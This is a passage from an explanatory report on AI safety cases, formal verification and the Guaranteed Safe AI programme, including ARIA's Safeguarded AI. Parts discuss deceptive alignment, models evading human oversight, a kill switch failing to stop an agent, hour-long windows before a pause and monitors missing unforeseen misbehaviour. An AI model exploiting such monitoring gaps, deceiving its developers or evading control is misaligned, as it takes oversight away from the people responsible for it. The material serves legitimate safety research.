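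Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply in their paper that a good safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, and that he is describing "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already made. The Nimrod case shows that paper safety can happen even in an industry with decades of experience, so copying that industry's methods is not enough to prevent it.

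Feakins and colleagues draw an example argument in GSN. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events. One is that the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each event, the argument lists measures during development, at release and afterwards. It does not claim that there are no other hazards, but it is only meant to illustrate the structure.

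### Are the old methods suitable for AI?

Lee, Zhu and colleagues start from nearly the opposite view in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), published in January, two months before Feakins and colleagues' paper. They argue that traditional safety cases are insufficient for AI for several reasons. Engineers specify an aircraft's functions before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. There is often no correct answer to compare a model's output with. And a supplier may change a model without telling the companies that build products on it.

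One proposal is a catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence for building a safety case. A claim may assert a property, set a limit, or address what the system can do. An argument may, for example, compare the system with an existing one or weigh its risks. The evidence falls into seven families, including experiments, expert judgement, data from use, and formal methods. Templates show how to connect these elements, and patterns cover common problems, such as handling changes to the model.

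When correct answers aren't available, one pattern is to argue that the new system is no worse than the one it replaces. This is often the best anyone can do, but the argument inherits any fault in the old system. Lee and colleagues also point out that nobody may ever have certified the old one. Their detailed case study is a program that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it doesn't show that the catalogue works for a frontier model.

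The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will not work well for frontier models, and Lee and colleagues keep the familiar structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A developer could follow York's advice about when to start the safety case and use the catalogue to write it.

### Where a proof could help today

Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, and note long-standing doubts about their usefulness even for modest software. The doubt about neural networks is well founded, but the doubt about modest software is less convincing after line 14 and seL4. A developer who uses a control argument relies on a good deal of ordinary software around the model, and some of it is simple enough to verify:

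| Part of the case | What a proof could establish | What would still need an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A small kernel enforces the access policy | The policy is right, and the hardware matches the model |
| Automatic pause | The controller orders a stop whenever an alert goes unanswered for too long | The monitor raises the alert, and the machines obey |
| Records | The storage software never alters or deletes an entry | The system records everything that matters |
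| The written argument | The main claim follows from the stated premises | The premises are true |

The automatic pause is like the controller of the guarded motor. It stores little more than a timer and a few yes-or-no values, so a model checker could examine every state. The remaining assumptions are harder to support. Robinson, for example, mentions a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since described a central control that stops further output within 35 seconds of receiving the order and does not depend on each research job to shut itself down. This makes the claim easier to support because it removes one assumption for each job.

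Even a perfect controller may stop an agent too late. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's targets in August allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert after a concern surfaced. Staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the activity. With 35 seconds for the stop itself, an agent could continue for about an hour. A proof could show that stopping it never takes longer than that, but people would have to judge how much harm an agent can do in an hour.

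No theorem establishes how well the monitor recognises misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, and it adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the models it watches. A developer can measure how often the monitor catches known kinds of misbehaviour, but the rate for kinds that nobody has thought of is unknown. Even a monitor that catches 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of catching all of 100 attempts, if it catches or misses each one independently.

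A large AI company also cannot realistically expect to formally verify all its isolation software soon. The computers that train frontier models use thousands of specialised processors and run far more code than seL4 contains. A developer could start with a small verified component at the system's boundary that controls what may leave.

### Published cases and legal duties

No AI company appears to have published a complete safety case for a frontier model. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere have published sketches and templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies. The nearest thing to a real example may be a report Anthropic published in October 2025 on the risk that its models would sabotage the work people give them. In it, Anthropic presents its claims and evidence and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible.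 The report covers only one kind of hazard, and a complete case would have to cover all of them.

The law does not require a complete safety case either. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying why they consider the risks acceptable, which is close to the purpose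 of a safety case.

Neither law requires a government to accept the argument before a company trains or releases a model, whereas Sizewell B could not start without the inspectors' consent. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The risk assessments it describes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models its own staff use, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. The September guidelines apply earlier, during training, and OpenAI can change them at any time.

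Feakins and colleagues regard the lack of industry standards as one of the main obstacles, because other industries derive many of their detailed safety requirements from such standards. OpenAI now wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

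OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values using internal code, so an outside inspector could not yet check whether a model had crossed the threshold.

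## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to prove advanced AI safe

The safety cases that OpenAI and its critics propose for frontier models rely mostly on tests, monitoring and isolation. Some researchers expect this kind of evidence to fail for the most capable systems. They want developers to supply a mathematical guarantee about what a system can do to the world, an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI.

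Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the most ambitious case for it. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, when it has harmful goals or a malicious owner. Tests can show how often a system fails in ordinary use. An attacker, however, looks for the rare input that breaks it, and a cleverer attacker will find more of them. The argument has four steps:

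1. If a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently capable AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
3. No AGI, however capable, can do what is provably impossible.
4. People can therefore rely only on systems that they have proved safe.

The first step uses Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. If a computer has finitely many states and no sequence of steps leads to a bad one, a complete list of the reachable states is a proof of safety. But the list can be too long to write down, so a system may be safe even if nobody has managed to prove it. A safe system may also lack a proof because the axioms leave out some fact about the machine.

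The third step holds only for what the model contains. Spectre let attackers use the cache to read secrets on real processors, even though a proof based on a model without a cache would have ruled out the attack. A capable AGI would presumably look for such omissions too.

A more convincing part of the argument is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, as long as that system didn't also write the checker.

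Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Every program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Graphics processors, drones and laboratory machines would likewise not operate without a valid proof. Few of the approved programs would be neural networks. An AI system would discover a method and write it out as ordinary code, or a second system would extract the method from the first one's network. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI.

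### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors, and so is Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex. Here the AI system may remain a neural network, and the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
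- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, as long as the world behaves as the model does.

In Rushby and Shankar's notation (A1, …, An, S ⊢ R), the world model supplies the assumptions A1 to An, S is the AI system, and R is the safety specification.

Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. This is why the third ACAS Xu property did not cover whether the aircraft stay apart. To check this, Bak and Tran had to add equations for the motion of both aircraft, which amount to a small world model.

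A world model also has to represent what its builders don't know. If they know how likely an event is, they can include its probability. Otherwise, they can include a set of possibilities, and the guarantee has to hold for every one of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale:

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
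|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: plain language that an AI system interprets | 4: formal logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
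| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by modeling a sensor rigorously and the people around it only loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a good verifier can't make up for a poor world model, since level 10 verification with a level 1 world model would give a short, readable proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

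### A DNA synthesiser that refuses listed pathogens

A DNA synthesiser builds a molecule letter by letter from a sequence that a customer orders. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two very different goals for these machines. One, which they count among the easy early targets, is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The other requires an AI system to verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit.

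For the first aim, suppose the controller stores a list L of forbidden sequences, each k letters long. When it receives an order x of N letters, it compares every stretch of k consecutive letters with the list, and it starts the machine only if it finds no match. The specification is

for every order x that the controller releases, and every i from 1 to N − k + 1, the sequence xᵢ … xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ is not in L.

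The verifier's task is an ordinary program proof, like the one for the metro program. The loop invariant is that none of the stretches checked so far is on the list. If the loop stopped one stretch too early, the proof would fail.

The world model connects the released order to the molecule. It has to include the assumptions that the machine adds the letters the controller orders, and that nobody can run the machine without the controller. Real synthesis sometimes adds a wrong letter, so the model also needs an error rate, and "cannot make" becomes "makes with a probability below a stated limit".

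The second aim changes all three parts:

| Part | Never make a listed sequence | Never make a sequence whose risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the machine turns an order into a molecule | How any sequence could affect people, including sequences that nobody has studied |
| Safety specification | No stretch of a released order is on the list | The risk of harm stays below a set limit |
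| Verifier | A program proof, plus a limit on hardware errors | A limit on the risk, derived from a model of biology |

Programmers could write the controller for the first aim and prove it correct today, while nobody has a world model for the second. But the first aim leaves the hardest question, which sequences are dangerous, to whoever writes the list, because the machine will make any sequence that isn't on it. Engineers can extend the rule to close relatives of the listed sequences, but biologists have to decide how similar a sequence must be for the machine to refuse it.

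### What engineers can and cannot model

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that proofs concern symbols, whereas a synthesiser is made of pumps and valves. They add that no car or drone comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Supporters reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. For example, adding a bolt and a sensor to the guarded motor made its safety much easier to argue. But this reply covers only what engineers design, which includes a synthesiser's controller but not the human immune system.

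Supporters also cite bridge engineering. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since helped to cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. A computer could check that a new design follows the engineers' rules. However, those rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI system whose goal was to make it fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and collapses anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure that usually correlates with safety may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it.

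Critics also object that the human body is too complex to model for such proofs. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and proving that an arbitrary new virus is harmless would take much more than that simulation. Some defenders reply that the critics are attacking a broader claim than the one made, since a machine can reject listed pathogens without simulating a body. This is a good answer for listed pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the broader screening system, and Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to reject any molecule that is not "provably safe for humans", so the critics are responding to claims that proponents have made.

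Dalrymple and colleagues offer three answers of their own. The first is that a world model can allow for many kinds of human behaviour. But if it allows for all of them, the safety requirement may be false, as with a car's model of pedestrians. The second is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a proof has to cover every route. The third, which is stronger, is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least records them, as the "book of assumptions" did for the Flushing line.

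Critics add that even with a perfect theory, people would lack the data to apply it. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. Some guarantees need far less detail. The monitor that stopped a drone before a wall needed only the drone's greatest speed, its weakest braking and its distance to the wall. These measured limits were enough because braking is simple, but nobody knows a similarly short list of measurements that would settle whether a new molecule is safe.

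The critics' last main objection is that AI will help too late. They accept that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but they expect only superhuman AI to transform the modelling of biology or society, and by then people would already need the protection. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building a narrow system that is trained only on mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a proof checker. This might make proofs easy to produce before anyone builds a dangerous AGI. The system would be less useful for building world models, because it would contain very little knowledge of the world.

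### Proofs written by machines

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro based their optimism on a trend. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and one from Meta had proved 82.6% in 2022. Later systems mostly write proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker, and have moved on to harder problems:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | 3 of 6 problems |
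| Aristotle (Harmonic) | International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | 5 of 6 problems |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | PutnamBench, university competition problems | 49 of 658 |

These results support the prediction for mathematics, but competition problems have short, precise statements. For AlphaProof, people had translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

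*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of completing proofs about existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most tasks in such benchmarks are short, so these percentages don't show how a model would do on something as large and interconnected as seL4. Newer models probably do better.

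In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported a larger example, in which the language model Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human help and proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. Many programs use zlib, so the result is better evidence of practical value than a set of exercises. But it is still one project, and its specification is unusually simple.

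### What cheaper proofs would leave undone

The zlib theorem would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged, since "decompressing" such a file returns the original. To exclude this program, someone must also specify the compressed format or require the files to get smaller. The proof checker can't detect the omission, because the useless program meets the specification.

The Flushing line gives a rough idea of how much effort AI could save by automating proofs. If AI had written and proved the models with no human effort, two-thirds of the work would have remained, most of it working out with the designers why the system was safe. AI could help with the other tasks too, but the designers would still have to confirm that the reasoning matched their railway.

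Language models also often write incorrect specifications. In *VERINA* (2025), Zhe Ye, Zhengxu Yan and colleagues tested them on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best models wrote a correct specification for about half of the tasks and a valid proof on the first attempt for fewer than one in twenty. Wrong specifications are more dangerous than wrong proofs, though, because the checker rejects a wrong proof, while a person may have to notice a wrong specification.

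Even people cannot write the specification for a general-purpose chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and how, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Learning the rule from human choices doesn't solve the problem either, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

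AI can help by criticising a specification or by finding a case where two drafts of it give different outcomes. A developer could show the case to the people affected and ask which outcome they want. Those people still have to choose, and they may disagree with each other. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over the proofs. She wants better tools for people to examine both.

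The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agreement on research priorities with more than 100 contributing AI researchers, treats guarantees for advanced AI as a research goal and does not claim that current methods can provide them for frontier models. This judgement comes partly from supporters of the idea, since Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped lead the work and are also among Dalrymple's co-authors.

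### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple has tried to put the scheme into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to let AI work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials through a "gatekeeper", which would release only outputs with a verified guarantee. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that the aim was to show that such systems could be profitable, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

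ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, many of them about combining different kinds of mathematical model. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams began to prepare applications in April 2025.

The plan then changed twice. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research just before applications closed. Dalrymple, then still director, said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. He expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA instead put the money into tools that let AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

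ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said that AI had advanced faster than expected and that it had been wrong to hypothesise that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA did not call the physical applications infeasible, and it let the existing projects finish. Still, the programme has moved towards software, where specifications and world models are easiest to write, roughly as the critics' objections would suggest.

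The new plan also resembles HACMS, which Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, started at DARPA. Blue teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a red team attacks it. These attacks are a good test of the proofs' assumptions, since attackers don't have to stay inside the model that the proof used. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists first-call awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each blue team and £2–3 million for the red team. Under a later call with no fixed deadline, blue teams work in eight-week cycles.

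The call closed in July 2026, and ARIA had not announced the winners by the beginning of December. The results that ARIA highlights are preparatory. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. This work is useful for a future world model but does not yet guarantee anything about a working AI system. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann leaves open how much AI agents can help if they turn out to be unreliable or badly aligned with their users' aims. A proof checker can reject an agent's invalid proof, but it offers no protection if the agent has also written a misleading world model.

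### An assurance case for the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to include every effect that matters for the specification, and to include too much rather than too little. Safety in such a model implies safety in reality, as in abstract interpretation. But the verifier checks only the model, so it can't establish that nothing is missing. In Assurance 2.0, replacing the world with a model is a substitution step, and its side claim that the model omits nothing relevant needs evidence from outside the proof.

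For the synthesiser with a list, the case would include at least these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The machine adds the letters that the controller orders, within the stated error rate | Samples of finished DNA, read back and compared with the orders | A valve wears out |
| The controller decides every order | Inspection, tests with deliberate tampering | Somebody replaces the controller |
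| The machine in the laboratory is the one that the proof describes | Records of manufacture, regular inspection | A supplier changes a part |
| The list covers the pathogens that the machine must not make | Review by independent biologists, with a date for the next review | Biologists discover a new pathogen |

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that countries or companies could check each other's proofs without much trust. The third claim matters here because anyone can check a proof on their own computer, but they need access to the machine to find out whether the proof is about that machine. Ammann lists this as an open problem. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. They would like a proof that the sensors catch every physically possible attack, which would itself need a world model of attacks.

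Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁴, this is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000. Supporting that value of ε with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 comparisons between the model and reality without a mismatch, by the formula for failure-free tests. The comparisons also have to resemble the situations the system will meet, and a hostile AGI would choose situations where the model is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro's objection to ordinary testing therefore also applies to the evidence for the world model.

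To limit this danger, Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear. Another option is to approve the system only for a short period and then verify it again. A synthesiser could read back a sample from every batch and stop if the sample didn't match the order. This check would reveal a worn valve but not a pathogen missing from the list, because that molecule would match its order.
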